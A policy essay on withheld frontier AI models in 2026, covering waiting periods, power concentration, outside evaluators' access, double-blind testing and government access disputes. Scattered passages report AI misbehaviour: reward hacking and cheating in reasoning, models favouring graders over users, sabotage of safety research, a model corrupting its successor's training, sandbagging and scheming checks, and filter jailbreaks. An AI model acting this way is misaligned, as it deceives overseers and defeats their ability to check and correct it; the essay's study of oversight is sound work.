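| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | After training | Use the model for research on improving future models |
| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days | On public release | Use the model to build its successor |
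| annawang's scheme | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | When an auditor receives the fingerprint | Use the model internally for anything except safety testing |

The table shows a weakness in Amodei's proposal. During the wait, a new model could still do other work for the company, such as maintaining its software, and a reckless model can cause damage there too. The wait also ends after a fixed time, whether or not the tests went well, so a separate power is needed to stop a model that fails. Amodei proposed one, along with compulsory risk assessments before internal deployment.

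The delay would probably be modest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14 days would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept the policy throughout. The six-week delay to training would postpone it by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

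*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The effect is small because the company can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the same group's forecasting model, so neither independently confirms the other, and Lifland stressed how uncertain the figures are.

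Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months for each new model, far longer than Anthropic's 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that after six more generations of models people could no longer stop AI, so six 14-day waits would gain a total of 84 days. He thought a company on such a path should stop, whatever its rivals did.

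Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A short wait can still be worthwhile because it gives people time to study a model before it influences the next one. Two weeks is enough to search test records for the kind of behaviour Anthropic found in July, but probably too short to find a fault that appears only over months of work or when many agents cooperate.

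### The power of a model nobody else has

Even a perfectly obedient model could be dangerous if the few people who control it misuse it. Vetting does not protect against this, because those people decide who is trustworthy. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a future AI system whose owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. At the lower speed, a million copies would do as much work as ten million people, though experiments and other tasks that cannot be sped up would reduce that figure.

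A company could use such a workforce to outcompete its own customers or to extend its lead in AI research. If the model's hacking skills were far beyond anyone else's, the company could also break into other organisations' systems and keep the flaws it found secret. Anthropic reported the flaws that Mythos Preview discovered, but the same model could equally have been used to exploit them. A government with exclusive access could use an obedient model to spy on rivals or its own citizens on a scale that once required thousands of officials, without the risk that some of them would refuse or tell a journalist.

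No company or government has publicly shown power of this kind, and current models still make mistakes that limit how much work they can do unsupervised. Whether such power becomes possible depends partly on how far the best internal models get ahead of those available to everyone else.

Patel gave several reasons to expect that gap to widen. When progress speeds up, the same delay represents a larger difference in ability. The Straits Times reported that METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, a three-month lead equals almost six months of progress at the earlier pace. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't advance research, such as building filters and preparing the model for ordinary office tasks. And if new models begin to replace many workers, companies may find it politically easier to keep the models internal.

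The revenue from selling access might not persuade companies to release their best models for much longer. AdamYedidia quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The letter estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that over 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, but they suggest that a company may come to value its best model more for doing research than for selling to customers.

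Companies also have a financial reason to keep releasing better models. On the same figures, customers still account for most use of Claude, and their payments help fund the computers that train new models. A company that stopped releasing improvements would risk losing customers to a rival. The gap is therefore most likely to widen if one company gets so far ahead that its public models remain the best available even when it holds back newer ones.

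Public release under Patel's rule would do more to reduce secrecy than to correct the imbalance of power. Users of a filtered model would know roughly what the company had, so the company would find it harder to keep a lead secret. But users would still lack the unfiltered version and the computing power to run a million copies.

Other checks would apply to the company directly. Amodei wants governments to be able to block internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, and wants evaluators working inside each company to verify its safety practices. He would also keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that liability is vital but thought companies' incentives made it insufficient. Courts can award damages after a cyberattack, but they could do little about a company that had become too powerful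 to sue.

Critics suspect that such rules would entrench the largest developers. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, and that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway. Exemptions help small companies compete, but they do not limit what the leading company does with a model it already has.

If the government has the power to block a model, officials could keep it from the public while demanding it for themselves. Amodei wants a defined legal process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland expected disputed judgements to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still preferred government control to letting each company weigh the public's safety against its own interests. A blocking power would be safer if it also applied to government users, and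 if a court or legislature could see the evidence behind each decision.

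## What do outside researchers lose?

A court or legislature reviewing a decision about a withheld model needs advice from people who can examine the evidence and do not work for the developer. When a company keeps a model to itself, these outside researchers cannot properly check safety claims about the model, study its failures or repeat experiments on it. Scientists in other fields also lose a tool for their own work. Each of these activities needs a different kind of access.

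| Kind of access | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries | Give the model questions or tasks and record what it does |
| Full reasoning text | Read what the model writes out before it answers, and look for cheating or deception |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further to find out what it could do without its safeguards |
| Weights and activations | Examine or change the model's internal activity, and rerun a test exactly |
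| Training records and earlier versions | Find out when a fault appeared and what the training rewarded |
| Documents and staff | Check how the company monitors the model and responds to problems |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Paying customers can usually query a model and sometimes fine-tune it in limited ways. If a model is unreleased, outsiders get no access unless the company makes an exception.

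It is hard to measure how much safety research these limits prevent, because experiments that nobody could run leave no published results. The best evidence comes from the few cases in which a company made an exception and outsiders found something the public could not have found.

### Checking a company's safety claims

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The wording mattered because the company's threshold for automated research depends on a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with a private version of the report, which METR had read. The private version was less certain and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

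METR had also seen other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that it had.

Reasoning text can expose behaviour that a model's final answers conceal. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning before releasing the model in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI reviewer found many cases of cheating in the text. Access to the reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models would sabotage safety research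 in a simulated AI company. They had the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 acted as it did. METR had access to GPT-5 that the Institute's researchers lacked because the developer decides what each tester may see.

Other checks depend on documents and conversations. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions with more non-public evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected, among other things, to the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. Any competent statistician with access to the full survey could have raised those points.

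### Studying new kinds of failure

Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before its release, which is too late to find some faults. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives the example of a model that corrupts its successor's training while still in internal use (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Apollo argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. How dangerous a model is also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a tester cannot examine by sending the model questions.

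*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research's joint work with OpenAI, reports that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on, models increasingly favoured what their grader would reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for. Researchers can see such a trend only by comparing versions from different stages of training, and customers get just the final one.

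Researchers also need freedom to investigate unexpected findings. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wanted outsiders to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. An agreement that lets them check only the company's list of claims would prevent this.

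The number of researchers also matters. If each team has a 10% chance of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one of twenty independent teams notices it is 88%. Teams inside a single company share methods and assumptions, so adding more of them helps less.

### Repeating results

A scientist who doubts a published result can normally repeat the experiment. Doing so with a hosted model requires the same model version, settings and surrounding software, all of which the developer controls. Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face, said that reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that good surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a score for the model alone can mislead.

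Outsiders also need to know which results a company left out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study reporting that a leading developer tested 27 private variants of a model on a public ranking and then published the top scorer. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would be, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level. Another study it cites found strong signs that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

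Repeating the training itself is harder still because, as Özcan and colleagues noted, even open-weights releases often leave out the training code and data. Companies may also describe the data only in general terms. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, found that Google named broad types of data, such as web documents, code and images, but gave it 0 for disclosing how it acquired them.

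### Doing science: the example of mathematics

Unreleased models produced major proofs in 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician obtained with a research version of Claude. Secrecy about a model does not make its proofs less reliable, because readers can check them without knowing anything about the model. A mathematician can write a proof in the language of a proof checker, a program that accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone with the file can then rerun the check, though readers still have to make sure that the definitions and final statement express the intended problem.

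A verified proof is poor evidence of how good a model is. Suppose a company publishes two proofs by its model. The model may have attempted four problems, a success rate of 50%, or two hundred, a success rate of 1%, and the published files would be identical. Outsiders also cannot tell how many hints people gave the model, which approaches failed, or whether the same method would work on a similar problem.

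Outside researchers cannot use the model either. A mathematician with a promising conjecture has to wait for a comparable public model or persuade the company to run its model on the conjecture. The company therefore decides which problems the model is used on, and a doctoral student may spend years on a problem it could solve in a day.

Few fields have a check as good as a proof checker. Software comes closest, since people can run a program and see whether an attack works or a repair stops it. Other laboratories can make and test a protein that a secret model designed, but that takes money and months of work, and a drug also needs clinical trials. A forecast is easy to check once the event has happened. The only real way to check an interpretation of a historical document or an analysis of economic policy is for another expert to redo much of the work.

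Safety claims are among the hardest to check. A company can publish one example to show that a model sometimes deceives people, but no file could show that it never will, because that depends on everything the model might do. Outsiders therefore need access to a model to judge whether it is safe, even though they can accept a proof it wrote without access.

### Stand-in models and tests before release

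Researchers can try almost any experiment on an open-weights model, including fine-tuning it and reading its activations. By December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one, so outsiders could study many abilities that companies had recently withheld. But running a model with trillions of parameters is expensive for a university, and many experiments use much smaller models.

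A stand-in model is useful for developing methods and finding faults that many models share, but it cannot show whether a withheld model has a particular fault. Even models from the same company differ. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst hacking incident, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than two newer Claude models. A researcher with access to only the newer models would have badly underestimated the problem in Mythos 5.

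Contractors and government institutes that test a model before release at least have the right model. They can answer questions that take only a few weeks of querying it, such as how long a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards. But the developer usually decides who gets early access and for how long, and may also control what is published. For instance, Anthropic published the findings of the two firms that tested Fable 5.1. Institutes such as the UK's are more independent, but their access belongs to a single state. Testing before release also misses any model that the company never plans to release.

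### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He later made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for a law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work.

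OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce detailed its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and host | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its findings, though Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories |
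| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, earlier versions, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction, with limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with full reasoning text | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

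This access suits questions that outsiders cannot otherwise answer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests find no tendency to do so, the model never tried to do so during internal use, and monitors would detect reasoning about doing so. Only someone with internal records can check the claims about training and internal use. If the model never leaves the company, nobody else can check any of the four.

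Transluce's terms have a serious gap when a model is too capable to release. Because the model stays internal, Transluce could find a dangerous fault in it and be unable to tell the public, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings.

The host companies also control who takes part. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators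 find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Most of the work so far depends on nonprofits' own money. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, but received free use of the company's models. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Refusing payment protects evaluators' independence but leaves them small. METR's study used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could fund and support embedded evaluators, EconoTimes reported.

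In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and noted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also rejected the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A law could fix that weakness by making access compulsory, but finding enough qualified people with no ties to the industry would be harder.

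The resulting reports can also be hard to evaluate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which evidence was missing. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. Cotra thought readers should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their scientific judgement. METR's conclusions are still useful as the judgement of informed evaluators, but they do not meet that standard because outsiders cannot review the science.

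### Double-blind testing

To test a closed model on secret questions, an evaluator can send the questions to the company, but they may end up in a later model's training data. The company can instead send the model's weights to the evaluator, but someone may steal them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind tried a way to avoid both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

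The test ran in an enclave, a protected computing environment whose chip encrypts everything in memory. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch it off but has no other special control.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides compare this with the software they agreed to use.
3. The company uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions. Code runs only if both approve it.
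4. The enclave runs the test, sends overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

The evaluators never saw the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google never saw the questions or the model's answers. One set of questions came from MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks, and another from Singapore's AI safety institute, which tested for content that would be harmful in Singapore. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK institute, used only GPT-2 and public questions. Philanthropy paid for much of the groundwork. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, credits a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving.

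The method is a good replacement for an ordinary benchmark test, especially when the questions themselves are dangerous, as questions about hacking or weapons might be. It is much less useful for discovering new failures, because a researcher who sees only an overall score of 97% cannot investigate the other 3% of cases or any strange answers. In principle, an enclave could also run tests on activations, because it holds the model's weights, but the company would have to approve the code.

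The guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the chip maker. The signed fingerprint also identifies the software but doesn't show that the uploaded weights belong to the model the company actually uses. An evaluator can check a public model by comparing its answers with those of the uploaded one, but for an internal model, someone would have to verify the weights inside the company.

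### Secure research rooms

Some medical data banks let approved researchers analyse patient records on the bank's own computers and take away only results that staff have checked. A similar facility for frontier models could let visiting researchers read activations, compare earlier versions or fine-tune a copy that never leaves the building. Unlike in double-blind testing, they could follow up a surprising answer, and a second team could later repeat their work there.

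The devices and workspace that OpenAI provides for Transluce are close to this, but OpenAI approves the visitors. An independent panel could judge applications against published criteria and admit a critic whom the company would have refused. It could also set the publication rules in advance, such as letting the company remove technical secrets but not an unfavourable result. Apollo has a similar term in its agreement with OpenAI.

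A research room would do less for science in general. It would have few places, and a chemist or mathematician who only needs to query the model would be better off in a vetted customer programme. If the company paid for the computing, it could underfund projects it found inconvenient, so public money would be safer, perhaps with a legal duty on developers to reserve some capacity.

### Why developers refuse deeper access

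Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It redacted METR's study to avoid speeding up other AI developers. That is partly a safety argument, since a faster race leaves less time for precautions, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. Cotra pointed out that secrecy harms safety too, because companies learn about each other's precautions mainly from what they publish, and they seldom publish enough detail for a competitor to copy those precautions.

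Evaluators can also be a security weak point. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and spent a substantial amount of credit, then probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that held a frontier model's weights would be a far more attractive target.

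Some tests are themselves dangerous. People test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards weakened, and Anthropic notes that these tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles. Each additional team raises the chance that a setup mistake will connect such a model to real systems, as happened in Anthropic's own tests.

These are good reasons to keep the weights on the company's computers and to supervise hazardous experiments, but much weaker reasons to stop a visitor from reading a model's reasoning or activations on site, since the weights would not leave those computers. Commercial secrets are harder to protect, but a reviewer whom both sides trust could compare a redacted report with the original and confirm that the missing passages do not change its conclusions.

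A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give them the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

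## What happens to governments that have no access?

The British MPs who wanted METR's unredacted study at least had a national institute that could test some of Anthropic's models. Most governments had nothing comparable in 2026. The European Union spent five months seeking access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model. In June, a single US government order cut off access to two models for users everywhere, including those in America's closest allies.

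### Europe's wait for Mythos

The UK's AI Security Institute published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. Other European authorities knew little about the model. Politico interviewed officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, and only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. The German agency had not been able to test the model.

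The Decoder blamed a shortage of technical expertise more than European regulation. The British institute had £100 million in public funding and over 100 technical staff, and it could pay above the usual government rates. The AI Office, which enforces EU rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff but had lost candidates because of rigid pay scales and slow hiring. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, said Anthropic might be trying to limit leaks by admitting only the best testers, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity".

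Law was speaking to Schaefer (2026), whose article *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May without getting access. The US government was also an obstacle, because it opposed wider access on security grounds. OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by offering the EU its own restricted hacking model, along with briefings from its engineers.

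Anthropic missed a European Parliament committee hearing on 6 May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Two weeks later, the Parliament's main political groups called for investment in European models, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access in person. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing.

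The American order of 12 June then interrupted the plan. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

Anthropic did attend a second hearing, on 14 July. The committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a technical employee who had joined in April. Lexie White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that members pressed Greenberg on how Anthropic would protect Europeans and keep the model from becoming a geopolitical weapon. Greenberg pointed to Project Glasswing and warned that competitors would have similar skills within months.

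ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model and said it already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then, GLM-5.3, the open model that roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, had been available to download for about two weeks. Criminals could therefore get that level of skill before ENISA could test Anthropic's model.

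### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government ordered it to suspend all use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter cited national security but did not describe the threat. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

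The US government used export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on one company and one product by sending an "is informed" letter. Under the "deemed exports" rule, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. HSF Kramer notes that the department had sent "is informed" letters to the chipmaker Nvidia, but had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

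Officials based the order on the Amazon report about Fable 5's filters. Senior officials considered Amazon's technique a serious jailbreak, while Anthropic called it narrow. The New York Times later wrote that some of the officials involved had come to see Amazon's report as misleading. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It wanted any power to block a model to come from a law with a fair and transparent process.

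On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on restoring Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Allied politicians reacted angrily. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a British MP who complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission said the US export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's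 latest models scorches its hopes* pointed out that the order also conflicted with Washington's policy of getting other countries to adopt American AI.

### Was it a "kill switch"?

Many Europeans described the order as a "kill switch", a way for Washington to turn off technology that Europe depends on. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagreed, arguing that the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and used the only tool it had. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners.

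When that failed, US law offered no quick way to force a general withdrawal. Export controls cover foreigners' access but not an American's use of an American product at home. The president can use emergency economic powers only after declaring an emergency whose source is largely foreign. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. On this account, the order singled out foreigners because export law also singles them out.

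Christakis still thought nationality was a poor way to sort users. The order denied the model to a French engineer protecting a hospital but not to an American criminal. He also disagreed that Europe was better off without such models, because its banks and hospitals needed them to find their own weaknesses.

His account of the government's motives is persuasive. Americans lost both models too, and most of them also had to wait for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company limited to a small group from 26 June at the government's request. But American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back, while ENISA waited until September. Officials may simply have found domestic users easier to check, but European defenders still went longer without the model.

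The dispute about motives also matters less than it seems for a government deciding how far to rely on American models. Christakis accepted that one government had withdrawn a technology from the whole world without disclosing its evidence. Even if the next such order were justified, a foreign hospital would lose access just as suddenly.

### What a government loses

The most immediate loss is the chance to test a country's defences. Europeans benefited from Project Glasswing, because a flaw fixed in Windows or Firefox is fixed for everyone who installs the update. But an American company's search of its own products won't find flaws in software that a European bank or tax office wrote for itself. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that banks were especially exposed because they are closely connected and still use ageing software.

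Other officials were less alarmed. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using weaker models to find and fix flaws. Despina Spanou of the Commission urged governments not to neglect basic security. By one count, only 21 of the EU's 27 members had written its main cybersecurity directive into national law. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates would gain little from a list of newly discovered flaws. Losing access to the strongest models therefore harms well-run institutions that have their own software most.

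Regulators also cannot judge a model for themselves. They can read the developer's reports and the British institute's published findings, but they cannot choose the tests. A Greek regulator might want to know whether the safeguards work as well in Greek as in English, or whether the model can break into the control software that Greek power stations use, but the developer and the institute have little reason to check either.

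Economic dependence does more damage as businesses build more of their work around a model. Nolan cited official figures showing that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the Union. During the June shutdown, customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 or another company's model. Even so, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that its business was significantly hurt when its Canadian teams lost access. A lasting restriction on foreigners would be worse than the shutdown, because their American competitors would keep the better model.

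Needing access also weakens a government's bargaining position. CEPS complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning Anthropic, a private company, for a place in Project Glasswing. At the same time, the EU was preparing to enforce its AI law against Anthropic. Officials who need a company's help may hesitate to investigate or fine it. The government that controls the supply could also demand concessions on trade or defence in return for access.

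### States with no institute and no leverage

The EU could at least offer a large market, threaten to use its own AI law and turn to a rival supplier. Many countries can do none of these things. Project Glasswing had reached just over 15 countries by July, and the United Nations has 193 members, so the great majority of countries probably had no organisation in the programme.

Getting access might not help these governments much. Suppose a finance ministry with three security specialists received Mythos 5 and found 500 flaws in its tax system. It would still need programmers to repair them, and attackers might try to steal the list. Meanwhile, criminals who find American and European banks harder to attack may turn to countries that haven't had the same help.

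Countries without access can buy American AI as a complete package. The US government promotes exports of the "full stack", from chips to finished applications, through a programme designed partly for governments in the Global South. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* points out that a country that buys everything ready-made has little left to build on. Buying the full stack would also put every layer within reach of US export controls.

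Chinese open-weight models are the main alternative for governments without access. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. A state that fears losing access can depend on open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights once they are downloaded.

A government still needs many computers to run the strongest open-weight models, and China may restrict foreign access to new ones. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, told Fortune he feared that two dominant powers would each control part of the world. A country that depends on American AI packages or Chinese model weights would have little say in how either power used its position.

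### What the law lets a government demand

Most rules for frontier models take effect when a developer offers a model to customers. They don't apply to a model that stays inside the company, except in special circumstances.

| Law or framework | What brings a model within its reach | Does it cover a purely internal model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer places the model on the EU market | Only if the internal use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there |
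| California and New York laws | A large developer trains the model with very large amounts of computing | Partly, mainly through reports on risks and incidents |
| US early-access framework | A developer plans to release an advanced model | Unclear, because the framework is secret |
| US export controls | A foreign national gets access | Yes, if the company employs foreign nationals who use it |

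Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents about any model covered by the EU AI Act, evaluate the model directly and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But in April, Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on the EU market, which is why Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, thought the EU had been sidelined.

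The exception for internal use could become important. Claude Security, which scans customers' code, runs on Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic sells Claude Security in Europe, the Commission has a good argument that the Act covers the model, even if customers cannot use Mythos directly. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that is used only to help train its successor.

The Commission also had a stronger position with Mythos 5 than with the Preview, because Anthropic was selling the public version, Fable 5, in Europe. An official assessing Fable could reasonably ask what it would do if its filters failed. The Commission would lose this argument if a future model had no public version. Regnier had said in May that the AI Office would, if necessary, secure access using the powers it would gain in August. ENISA got access about five weeks after those powers began, but he credited "constructive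 engagement", and the end of the US controls may have mattered just as much.

The Act's code of practice adds little when a company withholds a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several others have signed the code, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The AI Office was already talking to Anthropic under the code in April, but the talks did not give the office access to Mythos Preview.

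The Act has a different weakness when a foreign developer publishes its model's weights. CEPS gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Regulators in 13 jurisdictions investigated it, and Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model. CEPS proposed putting legal duties on the sites that host such files, which would slow their spread but not remove existing copies.

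California's frontier-model law, SB 53, does more to cover internal use. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and must report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. Neither law entitles officials to test an unreleased model, and foreign governments learn only what the developers or the states make public. In June, the law firm Pillsbury noted that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

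### Early access for Washington

The US government has arranged to see many frontier models before anyone else. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework that lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency runs classified tests as part of the process, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order calls the framework voluntary and says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

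Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request and held off on a broad launch until approval came on 8 July. A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor will find the next request hard to refuse. The Center leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion.

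The order probably had to be voluntary. Just Security explained that the president could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. An informal request is much harder to challenge in court.

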